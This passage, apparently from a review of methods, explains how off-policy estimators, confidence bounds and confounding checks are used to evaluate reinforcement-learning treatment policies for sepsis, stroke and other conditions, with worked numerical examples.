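Long courses of treatment make the problem much worse. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes the standard sepsis set-up, which has 18 steps. If clinicians agreed with a policy half the time at each step, only one patient in 262,144 would match it throughout, and the AI Clinician's 79,073 test admissions would be expected to include 0.3 such patients. In practice, agreement is spread less evenly across patients, because those who need neither drug can match a policy at every step. The patients left after weighting may therefore be mostly those for whom the decision hardly mattered.

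### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids multiplying probabilities. It learns a function Q(s, a), the expected outcome of taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. The algorithm starts with a rough guess, often zero everywhere. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, it computes a target,

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the recorded reward and π(s′) is the action that the new policy would take next. It fits a regression model to these targets, uses the fitted model to compute new targets, and repeats until the values settle. The estimate of the policy value is the average of Q over patients' starting states, with the policy's own first action.

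Suppose a policy gives a vasopressor to patients with low blood pressure, then a second dose only to those who do not improve. In the records, 60% of patients who received a first dose improved and 40% did not. Among improved patients who then received no further drug, 90% survived. Among unimproved patients who received a second dose, 50% survived. The policy's value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The calculation combines steps from different patients' histories, so no one patient's treatment has to match the policy at both steps, and far fewer records are enough.

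This joining is valid only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. If the unimproved patients who got a second dose had mostly arrived at the hospital early, while those who got only the first had arrived late, the 50% would describe the wrong patients. The regression must also produce a value for every action the policy would take, and it can only extrapolate for actions that clinicians almost never took.

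If a learning algorithm keeps choosing the action with the highest estimated value while it searches for a policy, it will tend to choose actions whose values are overestimated. In about 450 runs on the stroke data, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* found that the values produced during this search were 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q-evaluation.

### Doubly robust estimators

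A *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's prediction and then uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [ Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + wᵢ × (Gᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

Suppose a model predicts that 84% of 1,000 similar patients would survive if given a drug. Clinicians gave it to 200 of them, so each of those patients has weight 5. At the predicted rate, 168 of the 200 would have survived, but only 160 did. The correction is 5 × (160 − 168)/1,000 = −0.04, which lowers the estimate to 80%.

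The estimator is called doubly robust because it works if either the model or the weights are right. The corrections average out to zero if the model is right and remove the model's bias if the weights are right. When both are wrong, the estimate can be worse than one based on the model or the weights alone. For a series of decisions, researchers apply the correction backwards from the last step, which reintroduces the products of ratios and their instability.

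The correction also disappears where researchers most need it. If no patient in the records received the treatment the policy recommends, every weight is zero, so the estimate is just the model's prediction.

### From an estimate to a bound

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced *high-confidence off-policy evaluation* in 2015. Its output is a lower limit that the policy's true value should exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The simplest route to one is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent outcomes between 0 and b, the true average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the observed average minus

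b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

If 1,000 patients were treated under the policy itself, with outcomes from 0 to 1, the margin at 95% confidence would be √(2.996/2,000) = 0.039. Observed survival of 80% would then establish that true survival is at least 76%.

Now suppose clinicians treated the patients, and the policy must match five decisions in a row. If clinicians made each of those choices with probability 0.2, a matching patient has weight 1/0.2⁵ = 3,125. Weighted outcomes can range from 0 to 3,125, so the margin is 3,125 × 0.039, or about 121, although the value being estimated must lie between 0 and 1. The expected number of matching patients among the 1,000 is 1,000/3,125, or about 0.3.

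A tighter inequality, the empirical Bernstein inequality, uses the variance of the weighted outcomes as well as their range. Its margin is

√( 2 × variance × ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range b now appears only in the second term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The table shows both margins for 1,000 patients and five decisions, using the variance expected at 80% survival.

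| Clinicians' chance of making the policy's choice, per decision | Weight of a matching patient | Expected matches | Hoeffding margin | Bernstein margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| 0.8 | 3.05 | 328 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 31 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 3,125 | 0.3 | 121 | 31 |

With 1,000 patients, Bernstein's inequality gives a smaller margin than Hoeffding's only where both margins are too wide to be useful. With 100,000 patients and a 50% chance of agreement at each decision, it makes a real difference, reducing the margin from 0.12 to 0.046. If the chance of agreement is 20%, getting the margin back to 0.039 would take nearly 10 billion patients under Hoeffding and about 14 million under Bernstein. The original 1,000 records would be too few under any inequality, because there is a 73% chance that they contain no matching patient.

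Thomas and colleagues tightened the limit further by capping the weighted outcomes. If most weighted outcomes are below 5 but a few reach 3,000, Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 patients is 116. Capping every weighted outcome at 5 reduces the margin to 0.19. Because capping can only lower the average of non-negative outcomes, a lower limit for the capped average is also a valid lower limit for the true one. However, capping removes almost all of the largest values' contribution to the estimate, so a good policy may look worse than it is. Researchers have to choose the cap using separate data.

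These inequalities apply to averages of independent terms, and a weighted importance sampling estimate is not such an average. Most medical studies use the *bootstrap* instead. They sample patients from the records with replacement, recompute the estimate, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the 5th percentile of the results as a lower limit. For example, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used 10,000 resamples of 6,928 patients to estimate the difference in value between a learned policy and the clinicians' policy.

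Bootstrap limits are narrower than the exact ones but only approximately valid. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) warns that such a limit can be wrong more often than its stated confidence level allows. If the records contain no patient with a very large weight, no resample will contain one either.

Their experiment also shows the opposite failure, which is failing to detect a real improvement. They used a simulated task in which a car has to climb a hill, so they could run each learned policy and measure its true value. Two of their three learning methods produced policies better than the older policy that had generated the data. The bootstrap limit from weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement, but the limits from a model-based estimator and a doubly robust one did. Radi and colleagues therefore prefer estimators that depend less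 on the older policy's probabilities. That advice is sound when a model predicts well, as it can in this simulated task. In sepsis care, researchers can't check a patient model by repeatedly running an untested policy on patients.

### Choosing among many policies

Developers usually train hundreds of policies with different settings and keep the one that scores best, which tends to be one whose score was inflated by chance. Suppose 500 candidates all have a true survival rate of 80%, and a developer tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 patients treated under it. The highest observed survival rate will be about 84%. In practice, candidates share the same records and resemble one another, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

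One remedy is to divide the allowed error of 5% among the 500 limits so that they all hold at once. In Hoeffding's inequality, ln(1/0.05) becomes ln(500/0.05), which widens the margin by a factor of √(9.21/3.00), or about 1.75. For 1,000 patients treated under the policies themselves, the margin is then 0.068 instead of 0.039. The factor grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching only 1.96 for 5,000.

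Another remedy is to choose the policy on one half of the records and compute its limit on the other half. The margin for 500 patients is 0.055, which is better than 0.068. But the developer then has less data for choosing, and the policy that wins on the first half may fail on the second. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) describe a way to use all the data for both steps. Their algorithm adds random noise to the selection, so that no single person's record has much influence on which policy wins, and then corrects the limits for the small influence that remains. They tested it on text-message notifications. Unlike the treatments in hospital records, these messages were randomised by the company, which knew every probability.

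### The Seldonian approach

A lower limit is most useful if the developer has agreed beforehand what to do when it is too low. Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built this decision into the learning algorithm. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure of harm, g, which is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and chooses a tolerated error rate δ. The algorithm must satisfy

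P( g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

It divides the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate policy that performs well and looks likely to pass the test, and the other to run the test, which computes a high-confidence limit on g for that candidate. If the limit is acceptable, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and current practice continues.

Their medical example used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Many patients calculate their mealtime insulin as

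dose = carbohydrates / CR + (current glucose − target glucose) / CF,

where CR and CF are personal settings that a doctor adjusts. The algorithm looked for better settings using records of simulated days. An unacceptable policy was one that made low blood sugar more common, because low blood sugar can quickly become dangerous. An ordinary learning algorithm that pursues a combined score can accept more low readings in exchange for fewer high ones, and when data were scarce it often proposed settings that did so. The Seldonian version kept the old settings until it had enough evidence.

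The algorithm can miss real improvements. If the margin is four percentage points, it will reject a change that appears to reduce days with low blood sugar by three points, even if the change works. The guarantee fails if a developer who gets "no solution found" keeps adjusting the algorithm and testing it on the same data until something passes. Radi and colleagues avoid this by using new data for every test.

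Cho and colleagues extend the idea to several outcomes. Their algorithm seeks to improve one outcome and returns a policy only if it can also show that no other outcome worsens by more than a set proportion. A hospital might use it to require lower mortality without more kidney injury. Like the Seldonian test, the algorithm relies on correct weights, so with ordinary records its guarantee depends on the same assumptions about why clinicians chose each treatment.

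### The AI Clinician's estimated benefit

Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI Clinician by weighted importance sampling with the bootstrap. They grouped patients' readings into states in 500 different ways and learned a policy from each grouping, using 80% of the admissions from the first hospital. They then estimated each policy's value on the remaining 3,417 admissions and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower limit. That limit was above the 95% upper limit for the highest-valued clinicians' policy.

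Selecting by lower limit is more cautious than selecting by the estimate itself, because it penalises policies with little support in the records. But the highest of 500 lower limits is still likely to be too high. The second set of hospitals provides a fairer test, because their admissions played no part in the choice. There, the median estimate was 84.5 (interquartile range 84.3–87.7) for the AI policy and 56.9 (54.7–58.8) for the clinicians' policy. These ranges cover only the middle half of the bootstrap results, so 95% intervals would be wider.

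The estimate of 84.5 is probably too high. Without discounting, it would correspond to a mortality of about 8%, when 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital. But the estimates seem to include the discount of 0.99 per step, because a mortality of 16.4% would give the clinicians' policy an undiscounted value of 67, not the reported 56.9. With the discount, a survivor followed for all 18 steps would score about 84, so an average of 84.5 would leave room for very few deaths. Komorowski and colleagues point out that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had all failed, so changing the doses of two existing drugs is unlikely to prevent almost all deaths.

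They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and that it rose as the difference grew in either direction. But the sickest patients tend to receive extreme doses, so a rule that recommended the same moderate dose for everyone could produce a similar pattern. Gottesman and colleagues, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), used sepsis as their main example and warned that confounding can make informal measures of this kind misleading. They warned that the high variance of the formal estimators and the way researchers condense a patient's history into a state can also mislead.

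Jeter and colleagues (2019) looked at the doses that the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients. A policy's estimated value is an average over all admissions, so a policy with a high value may still make some recommendations that no intensive-care doctor would accept.

Shortening the AI Clinician's four-hour steps would make importance weighting harder. If clinicians agree with a policy 90% of the time at each step, 15% of patients receive treatment that matches the policy throughout 18 four-hour steps, but only 0.05% do over 72 one-hour steps. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got their best and most stable results with steps of one and two hours, although this depended on how they set up the learning.

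### Testing the estimators with bad policies

Luo and colleagues tested the evaluation methods by applying them to policies that ought to fail. They used the sepsis records from which Komorowski and colleagues had developed the AI Clinician, but with continuous states and in-hospital mortality. The ten policies they compared included random dosing, no drugs, and the maximum dose of both drugs for every patient. They evaluated each policy on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients, with three definitions of reward and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 experiments.

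The table shows some of the results for a reward based on NEWS2, a British early-warning score. All values are negative, and those closer to zero are better. Conservative Q-learning deliberately underestimates the value of actions with little support in the data.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
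| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 (± 1.43) | −0.71 |

The clinicians' average, taken directly from the records, was −4.39. Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than the clinicians' doses. Under the doubly robust estimator, every policy scored higher than the clinicians, and giving everyone the maximum dose scored higher than conservative Q-learning. Almost no patients receive maximum doses throughout, so there was probably little data to correct the value model's overestimate. Luo and colleagues call the estimator doubly "unrobust" in this setting because both the weights and the value model were inaccurate.

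These results show that a score above the clinicians' average is weak evidence on its own, because a policy of random doses can achieve it. They do not prove that the estimate for the AI Clinician was wrong, because Luo and colleagues defined states and rewards differently, and Komorowski and colleagues had included random and zero-drug policies in their comparison. Luo and colleagues recommend that every study include such simple policies, plus one trained only to imitate clinicians. If a deliberately bad policy scores higher than the clinicians, researchers should distrust the evaluation method.

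They also found that conservative Q-learning outperformed the imitation policy on nearly every measure among patients whose risk was falling quickly. They see this as a sign that learned policies could help particular groups, but the result comes from the same estimators that favoured random dosing.

### Recent practice

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a more careful design. Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, which relieves breathlessness caused by fluid in the lungs. The records covered 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan. The policy made one yes-or-no decision a day for up to eight days, a far smaller problem than choosing among 25 dose pairs every four hours. Lee and colleagues learned the policy from stays in 2015–2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays in 2019.

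The researchers discarded any candidate policy whose effective sample size was less than 10% of the validation data. They also let the policy defer to clinicians wherever the choice seemed to make little difference. The final policy deferred in 36 of its 60 states, followed the clinicians' majority choice in 22, and went against it in two. In those two states, it always gave the drug, while clinicians gave it about a third of the time. When the researchers removed the option to defer, no candidate passed the 10% threshold.

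Across all the test patients, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% interval for the reduction was −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, which barely includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 points. These reductions correspond to about 35 fewer deaths overall and 34 in the subgroup, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from patients who passed through one of those states.

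The effective sample size was 3,168 for the whole test set and 550 for the subgroup. A mortality of 2.2% among 550 patients is about 12 deaths, so a few heavily weighted patients could change the result noticeably. Earlier treatment also partly determines whether a patient enters one of the disputed states, so the policy might change which patients do. Lee and colleagues found similar improvements with three other estimators and describe the work as a preliminary step towards prospective studies.

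Using several estimators is good practice because they fail for different reasons. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* reports four side by side. But agreement about which policy is better can hide a large disagreement about how good either of them is. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report that their learned policy beat the clinicians' on all three of their estimators:

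| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians' policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

The value of the clinicians' policy should be easy to estimate, since it is the average outcome of the patients in the records. Yet two of the estimators give a value about twice that of the third. Unless they use different scales, at least one has an error more than ten times as large as the claimed improvement.

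A similar check shows that *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a value for the clinicians' policy that is too high for its stated reward. The paper studied steroid dosing in 3,070 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American intensive-care records. Its only estimator, fitted Q-evaluation, gave 1.94 for the learned policy (95% interval 1.91–1.96) and 1.84 for the clinicians' (1.82–1.87). The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, plus at most 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar. Since 38.6% of patients died, survival and death contribute an average of about 0.23. Even if every patient had earned the maximum bonus on all seven days, the clinicians' average would be no more than about 1.28, well below the reported 1.84. The narrow interval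 around 1.84 measures only the variation between samples.

The stroke study had a narrower result. It ruled out importance weighting and used fitted Q-evaluation as the least problematic method available. With the standard reward, the learned policy came out ahead by 0.0069 (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.014, p = 0.048). When the researchers compared five families of learning algorithm on a common reward, they found no positive evidence for any of them. They then asked whether the small gain under the standard reward reflected better treatment or a confounded reward. A larger effective sample size would not have answered that question.

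## Confounding and the limits of patient records

An estimate made from past records matches a policy's true value, apart from chance error, only if three conditions hold. Statisticians call these identification conditions, and collecting more records of the same kind does not make any of them true.

*Consistency* means that a treatment named in the records has the same result for a patient whether the policy or a clinician gives it. It also requires that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. The condition fails when one entry covers several different treatments. The AI Clinician's fluid levels are amounts per four-hour step, so a litre given in ten minutes counts as the same action as a litre spread over four hours, although patients may respond to them differently.

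*Overlap* means that, for similar patients, clinicians sometimes chose what the new policy would choose. Let h be a patient's recorded history up to a decision. The clinicians' probability of choosing action a, b(a | h), must be above zero wherever the new policy's probability, π(a | h), is above zero.

Importance weighting, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimators all assume *no hidden confounding*, meaning that the records include every shared cause of treatment and outcome. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses the version for repeated decisions, called sequential ignorability. It requires that, at each step, among patients with the same recorded history, the clinician's choice is statistically independent of how a patient would fare under any course of treatment.

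Researchers can check overlap by counting, at least for common situations, but they cannot confirm the other two conditions from the records. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, a hidden factor that can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics. Heart failure also makes death more likely, so an analysis that omits it will attribute some deaths to the delay that were caused by the heart failure.

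### Why more data does not remove the error

Suppose a drug lowers mortality in everyone, and doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. The numbers here are invented.

| | Patients | Given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 500 | 400 | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 500 | 100 | 8 of 100 (8%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 168 of 500 (33.6%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

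In both rows, patients do better with the drug. Overall, mortality is 15.6 percentage points higher among those who received it, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

If the records include severity, importance weighting corrects the error. Each severely ill patient who received the drug has weight 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each mildly ill one has weight 1/0.2 = 5. The estimated mortality if everyone received the drug is (1.25 × 160 + 5 × 8)/1,000 = 24%. The same calculation gives 30% if nobody received it, so the drug saves six patients in every hundred. If the records omit severity, every patient seems to have had a 50% chance of treatment, so every weight is 2 and the estimate for treating everyone stays at 33.6%.

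The 95% interval for the apparent harm is 15.6 ± 5.3 percentage points with 1,000 patients and about 15.6 ± 0.5 with 100,000. The interval shrinks because it measures only how much the result would vary between samples. It doesn't account for the imbalance, which every sample would share. The true effect is a reduction of six points, so the estimate is off by 21.6 points at either sample size. The larger study is more misleading because its narrower interval makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

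This error can lead a learning algorithm to choose a harmful policy that looks like an improvement. Without data on severity, the algorithm would learn from these records never to give the drug. It would estimate mortality under that policy at 18%, compared with 25.8% under current care. A high-confidence lower limit on the improvement would look excellent, but mortality would actually rise to 30%.

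The Korean stroke registry probably contains a real case of confounding. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, recurrent strokes of any kind were about one percentage point more common in those who received anticoagulants, even after adjustment (p = 0.019). *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* warns against concluding that the drugs cause strokes, because the treated patients had had more severe strokes and only 527 untreated patients were available for comparison.

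### Prognosis hidden in the outcome

Even when severity is recorded, it can distort an evaluation that does not fully adjust for it. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, by Kihun Rhee, who works for the South Korean medical AI company JLK, looked for this problem in data from 44,894 patients at 20 hospitals. The policy chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

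The main outcome was the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee tried 14 reward designs. The standard one turned the score into a reward between −1 and 0, with a further deduction for death and a small bonus for a near-complete recovery. Another also penalised marked worsening within 72 hours. With that penalty, the learned policy's estimated gain over the clinicians rose from 0.0069 to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which would remain significant after correcting for testing 14 designs.

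The three-month score depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. To remove this influence, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's score from 743 facts known at the start, excluding treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation. Rhee then replaced each patient's score with the difference between it and the prediction, a step called *residualising*. If the model predicts 4 for one patient and 1 for another, and both end at 3, the first did one point better than expected and the second two points worse. Rhee did the same for early deterioration.

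| Three-month outcome | Early deterioration penalty | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | None | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| As recorded | As recorded | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Residualised | None | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Residualised | As recorded | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Residualised | Residualised | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

With both parts residualised, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). In a separate analysis of 35,744 patients with one-year outcomes, it fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the outcome used as the reward also reflects how ill patients were at the start, and the evaluation wrongly counts some of that as a benefit of treatment.

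Residualising should not change the estimated gain of a fixed policy if the evaluation already adjusts perfectly for the patient's starting condition. The model's prediction depends only on facts from before treatment, so the same average amount comes off both policies' values and cancels out:

(V(π) − average prediction) − (V(b) − average prediction) = V(π) − V(b).

The fall in the estimate therefore suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not adjusted properly for severity. Part of the fall may instead reflect a change in policy, because the algorithm learned a new one for each reward. In the fourth row of the table, residualising only the final outcome made the learned policy look significantly worse than the clinicians, so the estimates are unstable as well as confounded.

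### What the E-value missed

Before residualising, the gain of 0.0101 had passed a common check for hidden confounding. The *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, is the smallest strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) ).

If treated patients appear twice as likely to recover as untreated patients, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To account for the whole result, a hidden factor must have a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with either treatment or recovery. If one of these risk ratios is exactly 3.4, the other must be at least 3.4 too.

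The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that hidden confounding is an unlikely explanation. But an E-value covers only unrecorded factors and assumes that the adjustment for recorded ones was adequate. Stroke severity was recorded, so the check did not test whether it had influenced the result through the outcome.

The E-value of 18.37 is also hard to interpret. E-values are calculated from risk ratios, so Rhee converted the gain in policy value to a risk ratio with the formula RR = exp(gain ÷ standard error), which gives about 9.4. The standard error shrinks as a study grows, so a larger study can have a higher E-value without a larger effect. Rhee describes the conversion as non-standard, and other assumptions about the standard error raise the E-value to 36 or 302. The gain was only about 6% of the smallest difference on the Rankin scale that clinicians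 consider important.

### The limits of the stroke study

Rhee presents residualising as a stress test, not a causal remedy. If a gain disappears after residualising, it needs another explanation before anyone calls it a benefit, and even a gain that survives could come from an unrecorded factor. The method may also remove some real benefit, because doctors choose treatments based partly on the same facts that predict the outcome. Rhee estimates that this could remove at most 27% of a true effect. Correcting for a loss that large would raise the third row's 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still very small.

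The setting limited what reinforcement learning could achieve. Between the two decisions, 98.3% of patient features stayed practically the same, so the problem was close to a single choice. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The analysis also excluded about 4,900 patients with no three-month score, whose strokes were more severe on average. It ran only one algorithm with the full set of residualised rewards.

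As a check outside reinforcement learning, Rhee fitted separate outcome models to patients who did and did not go home on a statin. Residualising cut the apparent benefit of statins by 75%, but a small, statistically significant effect remained. This check uses the same residualised outcome, so it does not independently test whether residualising was appropriate. 90% of the patients received a statin, so for most of them the outcome without one is a model's estimate. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes, the kind caused by a blocked vessel, for any of the three drug comparisons.

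### Covariate balance

*Covariate balance* is a check on the weights that researchers use to adjust for recorded factors. If researchers have estimated the clinicians' probabilities correctly, weighting the records should make the treatment groups alike on those factors, as randomisation does on average in a trial. In the invented example, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients were severely ill. After weighting by the correct probabilities, both figures are 50%. If the weights ignored severity, they would stay at 80% and 20%.

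The usual score is the difference between the two weighted averages divided by a typical standard deviation. By convention, a score below 0.25 counts as acceptable, although some researchers use 0.10. Both thresholds come from experience rather than theory.

In the preprint *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Joshua Spear, Rebecca Pope and Neil Sebire applied the check to the sepsis problem. They kept the AI Clinician's 25 dose pairs and 18 four-hour steps but replaced its 750 states with continuous patient measurements. At each step, they compared patients who had received different sequences of doses up to that point. The scores did not meet the 0.25 threshold.

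That failure is weak evidence, because Spear and colleagues divided the difference between the group averages by its standard error instead of by a standard deviation. They did so because the groups had very unequal variances, and they acknowledge that the old threshold may not apply to this measure. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, even perfectly balanced groups would score about 0.8 on average by chance.

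Weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps on the test data and the first three on the training data. By the third step there are 15,625 possible dose sequences, nearly as many as the admissions Komorowski and colleagues used to build the AI Clinician. At later steps, some weights became so large that the computer could not represent the variances.

Reducing the number of treatment choices helped a little. With five fluid levels and no vasopressors, weighting improved balance in the test data for the first four steps. When Spear and colleagues also limited treatment courses to five steps, weighting improved balance at all five.

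Capping the weights, or dividing them by their sum, appeared to solve the problem over the whole course of treatment, but Spear and colleagues concluded that this was an artefact. At later steps nearly every weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally and the weighted comparison matches the unweighted one. Researchers who use these techniques to stabilise an estimate therefore cannot rely on them to check balance.

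Spear and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Existing sepsis studies may have a high risk of bias from hidden confounding or badly estimated probabilities, or the diagnostic may fail over long courses of treatment because its variance becomes too large. Their data partly support the second explanation. When they cut the training data to the size of the test data, the improvement in balance lasted for the same number of steps as in the test data, so sample size explains at least part of the failure. Under either explanation, the published studies have not shown that their adjustment worked beyond the first few steps.

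A balance check can compare only recorded characteristics, so passing it would not rule out hidden confounding, although Spear and colleagues describe balance as a test for it. For example, if a database records age but not severity of illness, weights based on age can balance age perfectly while 80% of one group and 20% of the other are severely ill.

### Sensitivity bounds

A *sensitivity bound* gives the range of policy values that would be possible if hidden confounding existed but had limited strength. Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as a number, Γ (gamma). Take two patients with identical records who differ in some way that only the doctor could see. Γ is the most by which their odds of receiving one treatment over another can differ:

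(odds for one patient) ÷ (odds for the other) ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 4, one patient could have a 67% chance of getting the drug (odds of 2 to 1) and the other a 33% chance (odds of 1 to 2).

Their simplest example has a treatment that does nothing. Half the patients have a hidden advantage and always do well, and the other half always do badly. At every step, doctors are slightly more likely to treat patients with the advantage. The true success rate of a policy that always treats is 50%. Standard off-policy evaluation looks at the patients who received treatment at every step, and with unlimited data it would estimate the success rate as

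Γ^(T/2) ÷ (1 + Γ^(T/2)),

where T is the number of steps.

| Steps | Estimate if Γ = 1.2 | Estimate if Γ = 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 61% | 85% | 50% |
| 18 | 84% | 99.8% | 50% |

With Γ at 1.2, doctors treat patients with the advantage 52% of the time and the others 48%. Few people would notice this difference at the bedside, but each step filters out slightly more of the patients without the advantage. Over 18 steps, the estimate reaches 84% for a treatment with no effect. A bound that allows for confounding at every step has to include both the estimate and the true value, so it widens rapidly with the number of steps until it rules out almost nothing.

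Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision, at a known time. In sepsis, that decision might be whether to give antibiotics on arrival, if the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. A crude lower bound divides every good outcome by Γ and multiplies every bad one by Γ. This bound is too pessimistic because a hidden factor that makes some patients over-represented in the records must make others under-represented.

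Their tighter bound takes this into account. For patients who did not receive the treatment at the confounded decision, it uses a model to predict the outcome they would have had with it. The fitting procedure penalises overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates, which pushes the predictions towards the worst case that Γ allows. For patients who did receive the treatment, the bound uses their observed outcomes.

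Namkoong and colleagues tested the method in a sepsis simulator with up to five steps, which let them set the amount of confounding. They compared a policy that gives antibiotics immediately with one that leaves them out of the first decision. With the true Γ set at 5, the tighter bounds showed that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The crude bounds showed this only up to 1.75.

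The method also exposed a false improvement in a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children. The better policy in that simulation used a speech-generating device from the start, but standard evaluation favoured a policy that began with behavioural therapy and added the device for children who responded slowly. With Γ at 2, the bounds showed that confounding alone could explain the second policy's apparent advantage.

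Data cannot reveal Γ, so the user has to choose it, ideally after asking the doctors who made the decisions what they knew that the records lack. The method assumes that only one decision is confounded, which would be hard to defend for the AI Clinician because doctors see the patient before every change of dose. Extending the method even to between two and five confounded decisions would need a new mathematical approach. The method also relies on importance weights, which Namkoong and colleagues found became a problem beyond about ten steps. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kallus and Zhou develop bounds for problems that continue indefinitely and demonstrate them on a grid-world task, a standard toy problem.

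### What target trial emulation can repair

Some errors come from a study's design, and researchers can avoid them without collecting new data. In *target trial emulation*, researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who is eligible, which treatments are compared, when follow-up starts and which outcome is measured. They then apply that protocol to the records as closely as possible. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias because eligibility, treatment assignment and the start of follow-up did not coincide.

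One such bias is *immortal time*, a period that patients must survive to be counted in a group. Suppose a study compares lung cancer patients who have surgery within six months of diagnosis with those who do not. If ten patients die while waiting for their operations, a careless analysis would count all ten deaths in the "no surgery" group. Hansford and colleagues describe a demonstration with a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, in which an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, suggesting that the treatment nearly halved the rate of the outcome. An emulation of an existing trial gave 1.12 (95% interval 0.96 to 1.28), compatible with the trial's result.

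Another bias arises when a study includes people who were already taking a treatment, because those who had died or stopped early are missing. An observational study of hormone therapy compared current users with non-users and found less heart disease among the users, whereas a later randomised trial found more among women given the therapy. Other researchers used the same observational data to compare women starting the therapy with women not starting it, and they also found an increased risk.

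Evaluating a policy that unfolds over time takes a further step, because a patient's first-day treatment may fit several policies. Researchers can place a copy of the patient's record in each matching policy's group and stop following a copy when the actual treatment departs from that policy. They then give extra weight to the remaining copies of similar patients to make up for those removed. This *clone-censor-weight* method closely resembles importance weighting and needs the same overlap. It fails if patients leave a group for unrecorded reasons that also affect their outcomes.

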